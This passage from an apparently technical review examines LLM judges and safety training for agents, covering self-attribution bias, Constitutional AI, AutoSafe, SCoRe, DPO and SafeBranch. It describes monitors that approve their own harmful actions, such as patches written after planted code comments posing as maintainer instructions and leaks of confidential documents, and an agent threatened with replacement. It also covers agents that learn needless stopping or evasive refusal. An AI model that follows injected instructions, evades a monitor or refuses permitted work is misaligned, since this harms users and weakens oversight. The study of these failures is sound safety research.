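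In one example, the original sentence was about mice that used to be diabetic and no longer were. GPT-4's first version described four rats without diabetes that had developed it, and both GPT-4 and the human rater scored it at −11. Two revisions later, the rats were "non-diabetic", but the meaning was still backwards. The human score was still −11, while GPT-4 gave the sentence a perfect 0.

Some of this growth could occur without favouritism. If a judge's scores contain random error and only higher-scoring revisions are kept, those revisions will tend to be ones the judge has overrated, so even an impartial judge would show rising "bias". The same effect probably contributed to the results of a second experiment, in which models picked the best of several translations by their own scores. LLaMA2-7B's self-bias was 8.75 with a single translation and 20.9 when it chose from 32. The same problem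 arises when a developer generates many corrections and keeps the one the model itself rates highest.

A larger model and outside feedback both limited self-bias. In the LLaMA2 family, the self-bias of the 70-billion-parameter model levelled off after the fifth round, while that of the 7- and 13-billion versions kept growing. Outside feedback helped more. A separate model with access to the reference translation identified the location, type and severity of each error, without supplying the correction. With this feedback, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini all improved their translations from round to round, and their self-bias fell. The translation about diabetic mice was almost right after the second revision. As in the mathematics experiments with *Self-Refine*, the models could repair errors that they had failed to find. But this feedback depended on a reference translation, and most agent actions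 have no such reference.

### The same action in a different place

Neither self-preference nor Xu's self-bias shows whether a model would judge the very same action differently if it seemed to come from someone else. *Self-attribution bias* is a model's tendency to rate an action as safer or more correct when the conversation implies that the model took it. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, tested for it in ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. A chat model receives a conversation as a series of messages, or turns, labelled as the user's or the assistant's, and the researchers varied where the action appeared:

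- **Fresh context.** The action is part of a user's message in a new conversation, and the model rates it.
- **Same turn.** The model writes the action and rates it within one response.
- **Previous turn.** The action appears as the model's own earlier message, and the user then asks for a rating.

The researchers did this in four settings. In the first, models wrote patches for SWE-bench issues and rated how correct they were, and the benchmark's tests showed which patches worked. In the second, the researchers planted code comments that posed as instructions from the maintainers and led the models to write security holes. They kept only the patches with such a hole and asked the models to rate the risk or decide whether to approve the patch. The third used 200 written computer-use scenarios, half of them involving phishing or scam emails. In the fourth, an agent with access to company email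 was threatened with replacement and could forward confidential documents to outsiders.

Khullar and colleagues used a statistic called AUROC to measure how well the ratings separated working patches from broken ones. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen broken one, with ties counting half. A perfect judge scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. When GPT-5 rated its own patches in a fresh context, the AUROC was 0.99. It fell to 0.89 when GPT-5 rated them in the same turn and to 0.92 when it rated them in a later turn. Ratings rose much more for broken patches than for working ones.

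A drop in AUROC from 0.99 to 0.89 can do a lot of damage to training data. As a rough illustration, assume that the ratings of working and broken patches follow two bell curves of equal width, and that the threshold is set so the judge accepts 90% of the working ones. The judge would then accept about 2% of the broken patches at an AUROC of 0.99, 24% at 0.92, and 33% at 0.89. If 60% of all patches work, 98% of the accepted patches would work at 0.99, but only 81% at 0.89. Real ratings are whole numbers and will not follow the curves closely, so only the order of magnitude of these figures is meaningful.

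The effect on decisions could be just as large. In one setting, a monitor was five times as likely to approve a patch that followed the planted instructions when the conversation implied that the monitor had written it. In the selection rule, this means $b$ rises fivefold, but $a$ cannot rise as much if the judge already accepts most safe patches. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the leak of a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a fresh context, but 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Reversals in the opposite direction were a fifth to a tenth as common.

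Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-4o, as an evaluator, rejected many actions that had passed its own check as an agent, but the two roles used different prompts. Khullar's experiment comes closer to isolating the cause because the action stays the same and only its place in the conversation changes. In the coding settings, the gap between the two placements was usually largest when a model rated its own patches, and often vanished for other models' patches. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches, for example, the AUROC stayed at 0.99 even when they appeared as Claude's own earlier output. A harsher prompt in the fresh context could also have lowered the scores there, but that should have produced an equally large gap for other models' patches.

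Developers can overestimate a judge because the easiest way to test one is on a fixed set of labelled examples, usually written by other models or people. A judge can do very well on such a test and much worse on the policy's own proposals.

The bias varies by task. In the computer-use scenarios, ratings shifted even though none of the actions came from the models rating them. But seven of the ten models, on average, judged essays about ethical questions more harshly when the essays appeared to be their own, though others had written these too. The conversations were short and the hazards simple, so it's unclear how large the effect would be for an agent fifty turns into a task.

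### Labels and longer reasoning

Telling the model who wrote the action had little effect by comparison. Khullar and colleagues put the patch in a fresh context and told the model that it had written the patch, that another model had, or nothing about the author. Each model's average ratings across these three conditions typically differed by no more than half a point on the ten-point scale.

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives labels a larger role. Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, each selected 20 story elements from a list of 200 and then rated one another's selections. The models wrote no prose, so no judge could recognise its own style. Without labels, self-preference disappeared once the analysis accounted for the quality of each selection and the strictness of each judge, and excluded two judges that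 barely distinguished between selections. At least 81% of those two judges' ratings fell on two neighbouring scores. With labels, a selection called "your own" scored 0.43 points higher on a seven-point scale than one attributed to "another language model", regardless of which model had made it. Claude Opus 4.7 raised its scores for selections labelled as its own, whereas GPT-5.5 lowered its scores for selections labelled as another model's.

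The two shifts are similar in size, since 0.43 points is about 7% of the distance from 1 to 7 and half a point is 5% of the distance from 0 to 10. Chae and colleagues also found that the direction of the shift can depend on the question. In a second test with research proposals, the "your own" label raised the overall score but slightly lowered the score for feasibility. Labels seem to have a modest effect, at least on stories and proposals, and a developer can leave them out.

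The evidence on whether longer reasoning helps is mixed. Chen and colleagues report that judges prefer their own wrong answers less often if they reason at length before the verdict. Roytburg and colleagues found only limited evidence for this after applying their correction. When Khullar and colleagues varied how much Claude Sonnet 4 could reason before rating the risk of code, self-attribution bias did not change consistently. These experiments measure different things, and more reasoning may well help a judge that is unsure without helping one that has the wrong premise. Relying on longer reasoning as the main safeguard would be unwise.

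### Judging in a fresh context

Khullar and colleagues propose copying the transcript and the action into a new conversation and asking for the rating there. In the disk example, the developer would give the judge the user's request, the file listing and the proposed command as material from an unnamed source. Developers of live agents have some reason to ask for the rating in the original conversation instead, because the system can reuse computation it has already done. Saving computation this way is hardly worth it for training data, where one bad judgment can affect every later task.

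*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) also provides evidence that the location of an error matters. Tsui planted identical errors either in a user's message or in the model's own response and measured how often the model still reached the right answer. For fourteen models without built-in step-by-step reasoning, the success rate was on average 64.5% lower, in relative terms, when the error was in their own response. At that rate, a model that recovered from 60 errors in a user's message would recover from only about 21 in its own. Tsui calls this loss the "Self-Correction Blind Spot", which is different from a blind spot in the sense of a class of situations where $b \geq a$.

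The models were evidently able to correct many of these errors but did not do so unprompted. Adding the word "Wait" after the error removed 89.3% of the loss. Tsui attributes the problem to training data, in which typical examples of good answers almost never show the writer noticing and correcting a mistake. Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 5,306 reasoning examples, many of which included such corrections, reduced the loss by 76.0%. Models trained for long reasoning showed little or no loss. This seems to conflict with Khullar's results, but Tsui planted the errors and tested whether the model would correct an answer, while Khullar's strongest effects came from models rating actions they had actually produced.

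Tsui also tested the remedy on errors that models had made on their own, in mathematics and factual questions, and had not corrected. When the same errors appeared in a user's message in a fresh context, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. They may have missed the rest because they lacked knowledge or for some other reason that a change of speaker couldn't fix.

The checkers in Lu's experiments also received only a problem and a proposed answer, with nothing to suggest who had written it, and they still gained least from checking their own answers. A fresh context removes the influence of apparent authorship, but if the agent acted on the false assumption that a junction is an ordinary folder, the same model will make that assumption in a new conversation.

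Using a different model as the judge addresses more of the problem, and Lu's results favour one from another family, but this doesn't guarantee a low $b$. *Let's Think in Two Steps* (2025) tested models as judges of about 1,300 trajectories by other agents in web and desktop tasks. The judges were too generous, in some cases flagging only 50% of the failures, and their reasoning often explained away the agent's mistakes. The desktop agent succeeded in 22% of its attempts. Even a judge that accepted all of those successes would raise their share of the data to only 36% if it also accepted half of the failures.

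A developer therefore needs to measure $a$ and $b$ on the current policy's own proposals, in the format used for the real judging, with labels from people, tests or a simulator. Measuring the averages is practical. With 100 proposals known to be unsafe, an estimate of $b = 0.3$ has a standard error of about 0.05. But if only ten of them involve linked folders, the standard error for that class is about 0.14, and the developer could easily miss a blind spot there.

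## Critique, revision and fine-tuning

The simplest training method takes a bad output, has a model criticise and revise it, and fine-tunes on the revision. Anthropic developed this method for chat. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, trained an assistant to be harmless without any human labels marking replies as harmful. In place of labels they used a "constitution" of roughly ten written principles, along with a few worked examples. The first phase of training had five steps:

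1. A model trained only to be helpful answers a prompt that crowdworkers wrote to bait it into harmful content.
2. The researchers add a request to criticise the answer according to a principle, and the model writes a critique.
3. They add a request to rewrite the answer, and the model revises it.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat, each time with a principle drawn at random.
5. The researchers fine-tune a pretrained model on the original prompts, each paired with its final revision.

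In one example, a user asks for help getting into a neighbour's wifi and the model recommends a made-up hacking app. The model then writes a critique saying that this would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal, and a revision that advises against it for those reasons. The training example contains only the question and the revision, which is cue removal as defined earlier.

Bai and colleagues found that repeated revisions made the replies progressively less harmful, and that writing a critique first worked better than revising directly. This is a better result than Huang and colleagues got from self-criticism in mathematics. One likely reason is that the first replies were usually harmful, so there were few good replies that revision could make worse. The principles also specified what kind of fault to look for.

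In these steps, no judge checks the final revisions before they go into the training data. That may be tolerable in chat, where the harm is usually visible in the text of the reply. An agent's command may not show the harm. For example, the command that deletes `old_data` is the same whether or not anyone needs the files.

The supervised phase was also just preparation for reinforcement learning. In this second phase, the model judged which of two replies better followed a principle, and training on those judgments improved the assistant significantly further. Constitutional AI is therefore only weak evidence that fine-tuning on revisions alone is enough, even for chat.

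In *Constitution or Collapse?*, Zhang (2025) repeated the whole procedure with Llama 3-8B, a much smaller model than Anthropic's, which had about 52 billion parameters. The success rate of attacks fell by 40.8% and the helpfulness score by 9.8%. The final model showed clear signs of *model collapse*, a decline in quality that can follow training on model-written text. Zhang suspects that a small model's revisions are too poor to learn from. But the collapse appeared after the second phase, training on preference pairs, so the fine-tuning on revisions may not have caused it.

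### From replies to actions

AutoSafe applies the same idea to agents and adds a judge. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SafeAgent*, published it under that new name at ACL, a leading conference on language processing. The main results match those of the 2025 preprint, and the new version adds several checks. The loop of evaluation and reflection described earlier is the fourth of its five steps:

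1. GPT-4o receives a set of tools and a type of harm, such as data loss, and writes a user instruction that could lead to that harm. It also writes down what might go wrong and what a careful agent should achieve.
2. The agent starts on the task in an environment that GPT-4o simulates. In some runs the simulator deliberately returns dangerous material, such as an email with a phishing link.
3. An evaluator checks each action before it runs. At the first unsafe one the run stops, and the instruction together with all the earlier steps becomes a *risk scenario*.
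4. The agent acts again in that scenario, with a comment from the reflector after each rejected action, until the evaluator accepts one or ten rounds have passed.
5. The developers fine-tune the agent's model on the scenario and the accepted action.

The dataset contained more than 600 scenarios with safe actions. According to Zhou and colleagues, each scenario took about a minute and cost about 10 cents to generate. They estimate that a person needs 0.3 hours to annotate one, which would cost $6 to $7.50 at the wages they cite. The runs were short, averaging 2.63 steps before the unsafe action and having at most nine.

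The table gives percentages before and after training. "Safe" means the evaluator accepted the agent's action in a single try, and "useful" means human raters thought the agent had done what the task required.

| Model | ToolEmu: safe | SEDA: safe | 32 real cases: safe | ToolEmu: useful | SEDA: useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.0 → 58.0 | 12.0 → 62.0 | 31.3 → 62.5 | 40.0 → 91.8 | 30.0 → 74.0 |
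| Llama 3.1 70B | 20.0 → 64.0 | 16.3 → 64.0 | 37.5 → 65.6 | 78.0 → 98.0 | 87.7 → 100.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 32.0 → 74.0 | 20.0 → 68.0 | 28.1 → 59.4 | 44.0 → 76.0 | 38.0 → 72.0 |
| GLM-4 9B | 36.0 → 78.0 | 26.5 → 76.0 | 46.9 → 71.9 | 52.0 → 80.0 | 40.0 → 72.0 |

On the two simulated sets, the safety score rose by about 45 percentage points on average. These gains are far too large to be due to chance, even with 50 scenarios per set. The low starting scores don't describe ordinary use, though, because the test scenarios came from the same search for situations in which an agent goes wrong. For the test scenarios, the search used a different model, Qwen-turbo, as the agent.

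The 32 real cases are terminal tasks. Three annotators collected 50 commands, tried them on real systems and kept the 32 that carried a practical risk. After training, each model handled eight to ten more of these cases safely.

To test whether the training carries over to new kinds of harm, Zhou and colleagues left two of their ten harm types out of training and tested on those two. The resulting models scored about 28 points above the untrained ones, and only 2 to 4 points below models trained on all ten types. This is encouraging, but the same pipeline produced both the training and test scenarios, so they probably resemble each other in other ways.

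Training also compared reasonably well with an external control. Progent, a system that restricts which tools an agent may use, raised the safety score of a Llama 8B agent to 88% but left its usefulness at 24%. Zhou and colleagues report that the trained agent scored 62% for safety and 74% for usefulness, while training combined with Progent scored 84% and 70%. On these figures the combination is clearly the best choice, so a developer who trains an agent this way still has good reason to restrict its permissions.

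### GPT-4o's part in the correction

Zhou and colleagues give conflicting accounts of which model wrote the reflections. In the main text of the preprint, they name GPT-4o as both reflector and evaluator. In the appendices of both versions, they write that the reflector used the same base model as the agent, to test whether the agent could improve itself. If the appendices are right, the agent's model explained its own faults, but only after GPT-4o had found them.

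The published prompt also gives the reflector a description of the result that a careful agent should achieve, which GPT-4o wrote along with the task. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete three notes with a certain title, but there may be more than three. The expected result is that the agent confirms with the user which notes to delete. With that in the prompt, the reflector hardly has to work out the correction, but a real user's request wouldn't come with such a description.

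The baseline safety instruction also described the expected result and the potential harm, but the open models still scored only 26% to 38% on ToolEmu with it. The description wasn't enough by itself, and the agents apparently needed to be told that a particular action was wrong and then to try again.

Zhou and colleagues report that safety rose above 80% after five rounds of reflection. Some of that rise would have happened without any comments, since five attempts offer more chances than one. But if the agent resembled the untrained Llama 8B, retrying can't explain all of it. That model acted safely in 20% of ToolEmu scenarios when given one try, and in 12% of scenarios it acted safely on all five tries. In most of the others it must have been unsafe nearly every time, so five fresh attempts would have produced a safe action in at most about 45% of all scenarios. The comments therefore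 probably helped, though much of the improvement may have come from the description of the expected result.

The same GPT-4o evaluator approved the actions used for training and scored the main tests. This is the most serious weakness in the evidence, because if GPT-4o wrongly approves some kind of action, the agents learn it in training and then get credit for it in the tests.

The evaluator's agreement with people was only moderate, with the Cohen's kappa of 0.51 given earlier. The formula behind that figure is

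$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the share of cases in which two raters agree and $p_e$ is the share in which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. If GPT-4o and the majority of the three annotators each called half of the actions safe, chance agreement would be 50% and actual agreement about 76%. The annotators' own kappa would correspond to about 81%, so people found these judgments difficult too.

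In an appendix, Zhou and colleagues also report that the evaluator was 95% accurate against human labels. For a single sample to give both that accuracy and a kappa of 0.51, about 95% of its actions would need to have the same label, so the two figures probably come from different samples. The kappa is the safer figure to rely on.

The starting scores limit how lenient GPT-4o can have been. It accepted 12% of the untrained Llama 8B's actions on SEDA. Unless it accepted unsafe actions more often than safe ones, it accepted at most 12% of the unsafe ones. If it was no more lenient after training, at least 57% of the trained model's actions were safe, and most of the improvement is genuine. But the share of unsafe actions it accepted may have risen above 12% after training, because the agents had learned from actions that GPT-4o had accepted.

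The ACL version includes two checks on whether the gains depend on the evaluator, both on terminal tasks. With GPT-5-chat as the evaluator, the trained Llama 8B scored 56%, compared with 58% under the original evaluator, and the trained Qwen 7B scored 72%, compared with 74%. A set of fixed rules that search for dangerous commands, such as destructive deletions, gave 79.3% and 91.1%. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the gains don't depend on the evaluator. But the published comparison doesn't include untrained models, so it shows that a second OpenAI model gives similar scores but not how much training improved those scores. The fixed rules are more independent, but they don't account for whether a deleted folder mattered.

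### The effect of retrying until acceptance

Repeating step 4 until the evaluator accepts an action makes the hardest scenarios more likely to enter the data with unsafe actions. Suppose the agent can't find a safe action in a given scenario, and the evaluator accepts one unsafe action in ten. The chance of adding an unsafe example to the data rises from 10% with a single attempt to about 65% with ten different attempts, since $1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 0.65$.

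Suppose that one scenario in ten is hopeless in this way, and that 80% of the proposals in the others are safe. The judge accepts 90% of safe proposals and 10% of unsafe ones. About 4% of the accepted data is then unsafe with one attempt per scenario, and about 9% with up to ten attempts. These numbers are invented, and good reflections would improve the later proposals. Still, a developer could reasonably treat an action accepted on the ninth attempt with more suspicion than one accepted on the first, or send it to a person.

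### What the trained agents learned to do

Some of the published examples show the desired behavior. Before training, Llama 8B was asked to clear old cache files and ran a forced deletion on several folders, including one inside a directory called `important_files`. After training, it first listed the contents of two temporary folders to see which files it could safely delete. This is the third and best option from the disk example.

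Other examples are less convincing. In one task, the user wants to suspend some processes to free up computing power. The untrained model forcibly ended a process belonging to the system's administrator account. The trained model chose a Firefox process instead. It mentioned suspending the process in its reasoning, but its command ended the process, which could have lost the user's work. This is safer behaviour, as Zhou and colleagues claim, but the agent still did something the user hadn't asked for.

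In another task, the agent has to move files whose names start with "test" into the parent folder. It has already listed both folders, and both contain a `test2.txt`, so moving the file would overwrite the other copy. The trained Llama 70B lists the parent folder again to check for files with the same name. The listing is harmless but repeats information the agent already had, and the example ends before showing whether the agent uses it this time.

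The judge also readily accepts corrections in which the agent ends the task or stops to get more information from the user, because its prompt describes these actions as usually creating no immediate risk. Its approval therefore doesn't show whether the agent has understood the danger or has only learned to stop. In three of the five published examples of safe actions by the trained Llama 70B, the agent ends the task, and in a fourth it asks the user a question. In one of these examples, where the task is to heat eggs in a microwave, the agent stops to ask about the heating time and other settings that might affect health, but doesn't mention that eggs can burst.

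Anthropic had earlier had a similar problem with a chat assistant. Crowdworkers had rewarded evasive replies to harmful prompts, and the resulting assistant often refused to answer controversial questions and could stay evasive for the rest of a conversation. Bai and colleagues therefore set out to train an assistant that explains its objections instead.

Usefulness scores rose for every model in AutoSafe, which probably rules out evasion by simply giving up. But in many of these tasks the careful result is to check with the user, so an agent that stops to ask can count as both safe and useful. Because 28% of the SEDA scenarios contain a malicious instruction, the trained Llama 70B can have reached 100% usefulness only if declining counts as success or if it carried out the malicious requests. Neither test set contains ordinary, harmless tasks, which would reveal whether an agent asks needless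 questions.

Two further breakdowns in the ACL version matter for the disk example. When Zhou and colleagues divided the failures by severity, the trained models did worst in the lowest tier, with safety scores of 41% to 59%, compared with 62% to 77% in the highest. The lowest tier includes accidental file deletion, which the owner of the files may consider serious. Zhou and colleagues also claim that the agents stay alert when a risk appears late in a task, but the scores for risks that emerged after more than three steps were 33%, 33%, 67% and 100%, which suggests that there may have been only three such cases.

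### Training on yesterday's mistakes

Fine-tuning a model on its own corrections can fail even with a perfect judge. The clearest account is *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2024), which studied a related skill. The models answered a maths problem, were asked to look for a possible error, and answered again. The first answer and the request stayed in the input, so there was no cue removal. An answer checker provided the judgments during training but not in the tests.

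They first tried fine-tuning Gemini 1.5 Flash on two kinds of data. One consisted of the model's own successful revisions, in which a wrong answer became right. The other paired wrong answers with right ones that the model had given separately. They then added examples in which the first answer was already right and stayed right. The table shows the results on MATH, in per cent of all problems:

| Method | First answer right | Second answer right | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers spoiled |
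|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 52.6 | 41.4 | 4.6 | 15.8 |
| Successful revisions | 55.4 | 41.2 | 5.4 | 19.6 |
| Successful revisions and unchanged right answers | 53.6 | 54.0 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| Wrong–right pairs | 52.4 | 54.2 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| Wrong–right pairs and unchanged right answers | 55.0 | 55.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| SCoRe | 60.0 | 64.4 | 5.8 | 1.4 |

Fine-tuning barely improved the models' ability to correct wrong answers, and at best it taught them not to change right ones. Kumar and colleagues identify two causes.

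The first is a mismatch between the mistakes in the training data, which the original model made, and the different ones the model makes once training has changed it. The researchers tracked a model trained on wrong–right pairs and found that it got better at correcting a fixed set of the original model's answers but worse at correcting its own. They found the same pattern in programming. After training on pairs, Gemini 1.0 Pro could repair 59.8% of faulty programs written by another model, PaLM 2, up from 47.3%. But when the trained model revised its own programs, the share that were correct fell from 56.1% to 54.3%.

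The second cause is called *behaviour collapse*. A model can do equally well on the training problems by learning to find and repair errors or by giving its best first answer and leaving it unchanged. The models increasingly favoured the second strategy, and the last of the fine-tuned models stopped correcting altogether. Training on fresh data from the current model fixed the mismatch but not the collapse, which also appeared under ordinary reinforcement learning.

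Their own method, SCoRe, uses reinforcement learning in two stages. The first rewards better second answers while keeping the model's first answers close to what they were before training. The second rewards both answers and adds a bonus to the second, so that its reward becomes

$$r_2 + \alpha\,(r_2 - r_1),$$

where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $\alpha$ is a positive constant. Repairing a wrong answer earns an extra $\alpha$, spoiling a right one costs $\alpha$, and repeating the first answer earns no bonus. The second answer then beat the first by 4.4 points in mathematics and by 12.2 points in programming. Kumar and colleagues trained for only one round of correction and did not test agents.

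Not all of this applies to AutoSafe. Cue removal is meant to make the model's first action correct, so a model that no longer needs to revise has in a sense succeeded. The mismatch is a more direct concern because AutoSafe collects its scenarios before training, whereas DAgger collects new corrections after each update.

Agents could also collapse into always stopping to ask, even on tasks they could safely finish, if the judge nearly always accepts that response. AutoSafe's data makes this more likely, because every example comes from a situation in which an agent had just gone wrong. In mathematics, adding right answers that needed no change to the training data cut the share of right answers that revision spoiled from 19.6% to 2.2% for the model trained on its own revisions. The equivalent for agents would be to include harmless situations in which the original action was fine, such as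 deleting a folder that the agent has already inspected and the user has confirmed is unused. The proportion of these examples would need care, because the same addition to the wrong–right pairs produced a model that never changed its answer.

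## Going back to the unsafe step and pairing two actions

A developer who trains on preference pairs, rather than on corrected actions alone, must choose what to pair. Whole trajectories are the simplest choice, because the developer only needs to know which attempt ended safely.

Suppose an agent takes 20 steps to free disk space. In one attempt, it deletes `old_data` at step 12. In another, it lists the folder's contents at that step instead and finishes without damage. The attempts also differ in ways unrelated to safety, such as the command that measured the disk and the wording of the final report. A trajectory-level pair marks everything in the second attempt as better and everything in the first as worse. In *Verified Critical Step Optimization for LLM Agents*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026) object that training on such pairs penalises reasonable actions in failed attempts and reinforces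 poor ones in successful attempts.

A step-level pair consists of two actions for the same situation, meaning the same task and history. Here, one action deletes the folder and the other lists its contents. Such pairs are rare in ordinary logs because an agent seldom reaches the same situation twice and then acts differently. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a way to search for them in a web agent's logs. The developer groups the recorded steps by web address, page content and goal, then pairs an action that an automatic checker passed with one that it failed. *EvoCUA* (2026), a method for computer-use agents, allows a looser match. A vision-language model compares a failed attempt with a successful one and looks for a matching situation within a few steps of the error. The method also produces a pair for the situation just after the error. The preferred output in that pair reflects on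 the mistake, and the rejected one continues without doing so.

### The DPO loss

Most of these methods train on the pairs with *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization*. For a situation $s$, a preferred action $a^+$ and a rejected action $a^-$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a^+\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^+\mid s)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(a^-\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^-\mid s)}\right]\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

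Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the *reference policy*, usually a frozen copy of the model from before DPO, and $\beta$ is a positive constant.

The loss comes from a standard reinforcement learning objective, which rewards good actions but penalizes the policy for moving away from the reference, with the constant $\beta$ setting the strength of the penalty. For the policy that best meets this objective, the reward of an action equals $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the situation. If the probability that one action beats another is $\sigma$ of the difference between their rewards, that term cancels, because both actions belong to the same situation. The developer can then train the policy on the pairs directly, without a separate reward model.

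Suppose the policy initially gives the listing command a probability of 0.05 and the deletion 0.60. Before training, the policy equals the reference, both logarithms are zero, and the loss is $-\log 0.5 \approx 0.693$. Training then raises the listing command to 0.20 and lowers the deletion to 0.30. With $\beta = 0.1$, the calculation is

$$0.1 \times \left[\log\frac{0.20}{0.05} - \log\frac{0.30}{0.60}\right] = 0.1 \times [1.386 + 0.693] \approx 0.208,$$

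and the loss falls to $-\log\sigma(0.208) \approx 0.595$. The deletion is still the more probable of the two actions. DPO measures how far the odds have moved from the reference, in this case by a factor of eight, and not which action is now ahead.

A higher $\beta$ makes the same change lower the loss more. With $\beta = 0.5$, the loss would fall to about 0.303. Each pair changes the weights less as the loss falls, so a higher $\beta$ tends to keep the policy closer to the reference.

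The loss can also fall while the safe action becomes less likely. If the probability of the listing command dropped from 0.05 to 0.025 and that of the deletion from 0.60 to 0.075, the loss would fall to about 0.626. The other 90% of the probability would go to actions no judge has examined. Developers often fine-tune on the preferred actions first, which at least makes those actions more probable at the start of DPO.

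When the pair consists of whole trajectories, the loss contains a sum of logarithms over every step of both, so the policy can lower it without changing its behavior at the decisive step. In the 20-step example, the policy could reach the same loss of 0.595 by raising the probability of each of the other 19 steps in the safe attempt by about 12%, while remaining just as likely to delete the folder as before.

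### From a dirty plate to a training pair

SafeBranch, which Lee and colleagues developed for simulated household agents, creates the second action by returning to the unsafe step. In one of its tasks, the agent has to take a peach from the fridge and put it on a dirty plate. To do this safely, the agent must wipe the plate first and close the fridge afterwards. Applied to this task, the method works as follows:

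1. The actor, Qwen3-VL-32B, opens the fridge and proposes to place the peach on the plate. The simulator checks the proposal against the task's written safety rules and detects a violation.
2. GPT-4o receives an image of the scene, the history and the violated rule, and writes short feedback.
3. The simulator restores the environment to its state before the unsafe step.
4. The actor reads the feedback and proposes to wipe the plate.
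5. The researchers remove the feedback and pair wiping with placing, both as responses to the original input.
6. GPT-4o checks the pair, and the researchers review those that it accepts.
7. The actor trains briefly on the preferred actions, then on the pairs with DPO.

The simulator detects some violations, such as a fridge left open, only after the actor has completed the task. GPT-4o then selects the step to return to. If the only mistake was leaving the fridge open, the actor can close it without repeating the other steps.

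Lee and colleagues rejected the simpler option of asking the actor again without feedback, because the actor would probably repeat the unsafe action. If the safe action has a probability of 0.05, ten samples would include it only about 40% of the time. With equal computing time, SafeBranch produced about 5.2 times as many usable pairs as ordinary repeated sampling.

GPT-4o contributes more to the correction than the division of labour suggests. In a published example, the actor proposes to wipe a running electric fan with a wet paper towel. GPT-4o's feedback is to turn the fan off first, and the actor's corrected action is the same. The prompt requires GPT-4o to name the corrective action whenever a single action is enough. In such cases, the actor supplies only the format and a sentence of reasoning, while the decision comes from GPT-4o, a stronger model that is given the violated rule.

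### What the filter removes

The filter accepts a pair only if the corrected action resolves the violation and the original input justifies that action without facts that only the feedback supplied. The actor must also be able to carry out the action from the restored state without giving up on the task. This requirement excludes stopping, which AutoSafe's judge readily accepted.

The simulator's rules flagged 853 violations, 268 before an action ran and 585 at the end of an episode. These yielded 753 raw pairs, or 743 after removing duplicates. GPT-4o accepted 675 of them, and the researchers kept 633 after their own review. They trained on the 475 pairs from the 78 training tasks and set aside the 158 from the 32 evaluation tasks.

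In a manual check of 100 pairs, GPT-4o's verdicts matched human labels 93% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.84. AutoSafe's evaluator had a kappa of only 0.51. GPT-4o probably did better because it had a specific violation to check. But it rejected few pairs apart from those in which the "corrected" action was an exact copy of the rejected one. There were 67 such copies among the candidate pairs, and GPT-4o rejected 60 of them and only eight other pairs. Human reviewers removed the seven remaining copies and another 35 pairs, so they caught more of the less obvious faults than GPT-4o did.

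Some doubtful pairs probably remained. In 390 of the 743 candidates, an earlier action or state explained why the step was unsafe, and only 255 of these branches avoided the hazard after the correction. The filters removed 110 pairs in total, so at least 25 of the other 135 stayed in the pool. The corrected action in such a pair may still have been an improvement, because the actor could have created the hazard again at a later step.

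### Results on 32 tasks

The table shows the share of tasks completed safely, then the share completed at all. Lee and colleagues tested on the 32 evaluation tasks and on the two larger variants of the benchmark described earlier.

| Training | 32 evaluation tasks | Extra object in the scene | Different target object |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.031 / 0.656 | 0.051 / 0.899 | 0.048 / 0.803 |
| Fine-tuning on corrected actions | 0.219 / 0.594 | 0.347 / 0.714 | 0.434 / 0.755 |
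| DPO on whole trajectories | 0.000 / 0.656 | 0.118 / 0.613 | 0.075 / 0.748 |
| The same, both trajectories successful | 0.000 / 0.594 | 0.097 / 0.796 | 0.063 / 0.774 |
| SafeBranch | 0.281 / 0.594 | 0.355 / 0.819 | 0.469 / 0.694 |

After training, the actor safely completed nine of the 32 evaluation tasks, up from one. This was a far larger gain than the same actor achieved by checking its own actions at run time. The number of tasks it completed overall, safely or not, fell from 21 to 19. Of the 23 tasks it did not complete safely, it failed to finish 13, and in nine of the other ten it left a hazard at the end.

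The evidence that pairs work better than fine-tuning is weak. The scores of 0.281 and 0.219 correspond to nine and seven of the 32 tasks, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Lee and colleagues also used the same tasks to choose the best checkpoint, a version of the model saved during training. SafeBranch's 0.281 is the best of seven checkpoints, and fine-tuning's 0.219 is the best of five. The next SafeBranch checkpoint scored 0.161 and the last 0.034. Lee and colleagues trained each model only once, so the results don't show how much scores vary between training runs.

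SafeBranch led fine-tuning in safe success by about one task out of 147 on one of the larger variants and five out of 138 on the other. Its lead was larger in the share of individual safety rules satisfied, at 0.589 against 0.390 when the scene contained an extra object. But the size of this lead is uncertain, because a breakdown by hazard type gives the same checkpoint 0.535 across both variants, which is lower than the main results for either one (0.589 and 0.795).

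The variants are also a weaker test of new situations than the label "out-of-distribution" suggests. Both sets keep the original safety rules. In the extra-object set, each source task supplied at most two variants, so at most 64 of the 147 variants come from the 32 evaluation tasks. Some of the rest probably come from training tasks. This could partly explain why SafeBranch scored higher on the variants than on the original tasks, although the untrained actor also completed more of the variants.

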